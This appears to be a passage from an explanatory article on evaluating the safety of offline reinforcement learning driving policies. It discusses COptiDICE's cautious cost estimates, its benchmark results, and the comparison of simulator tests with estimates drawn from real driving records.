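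COptiDICE, from the 2022 paper of the same name by Lee, Paduraru and colleagues, avoids multiplying weights together as importance sampling does. It weights each recorded state-action pair by how often the new policy would visit that pair, divided by how often the pair appears in the data. In the two-bend example, a recorded cut has a weight of 5, and no drive needs a weight of 25. Because the learned weights can be wrong, the method finds the highest cost among all slightly altered versions of the data distribution and keeps that figure, rather than the plain cost estimate, within the limit.

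Altering the distribution changes how much each recorded violation counts, but it can't add violations that nobody recorded, so if the data contain no cost, the cautious estimate is also zero.

DSRL's data contain plenty of high-cost episodes, so a lack of them can't be the main problem there. COptiDICE still exceeded the cost limit on 30 of the 38 tasks in the scores that Brahmanage and Kumar reproduce from the benchmark. Those scores don't separate errors in the cost estimate from other faults, such as errors in turning the weights into a policy. But they give a reason to doubt that a cautious estimate during training removes the need for a later test.

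### An assumed world and a real one

A simulator lets researchers observe the new policy in an assumed world. Records let them observe the real world under other policies.

| | Test in a simulator | Estimate from real records |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the actions | The new policy | Earlier drivers or policies |
| Physics and other traffic | A model | Real |
| Cost labels | Complete, under the programmed rule | Only what someone recorded or labeled later |
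| Rare accidents | Countable over many episodes, if the model includes their cause | Only those that happened |
| What more data can't fix | Errors in the model | Actions that nobody took |

The two methods have different weaknesses, so agreement between them is better evidence than either alone. An operator can also use the records to check the simulator by running a copy of the old policy in it. If real drives average 8 unsafe steps and simulated ones average 3, the simulator undercounts unsafe steps, at least for that way of driving. A match would be reassuring only for the situations the old policy gets into. Where the new policy does something the old one never did, the records contain no outcomes to check the simulator against.

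Researchers could measure how often that happens by running the new policy in the simulator and counting the steps at which its state and action have no close match in the real records. If the count is near zero, the records can support much of the cost estimate. If a fifth of a car's steps have no close match, its simulated cost depends heavily on untested physics, and a supervised trial at low speed would be a sensible next step.
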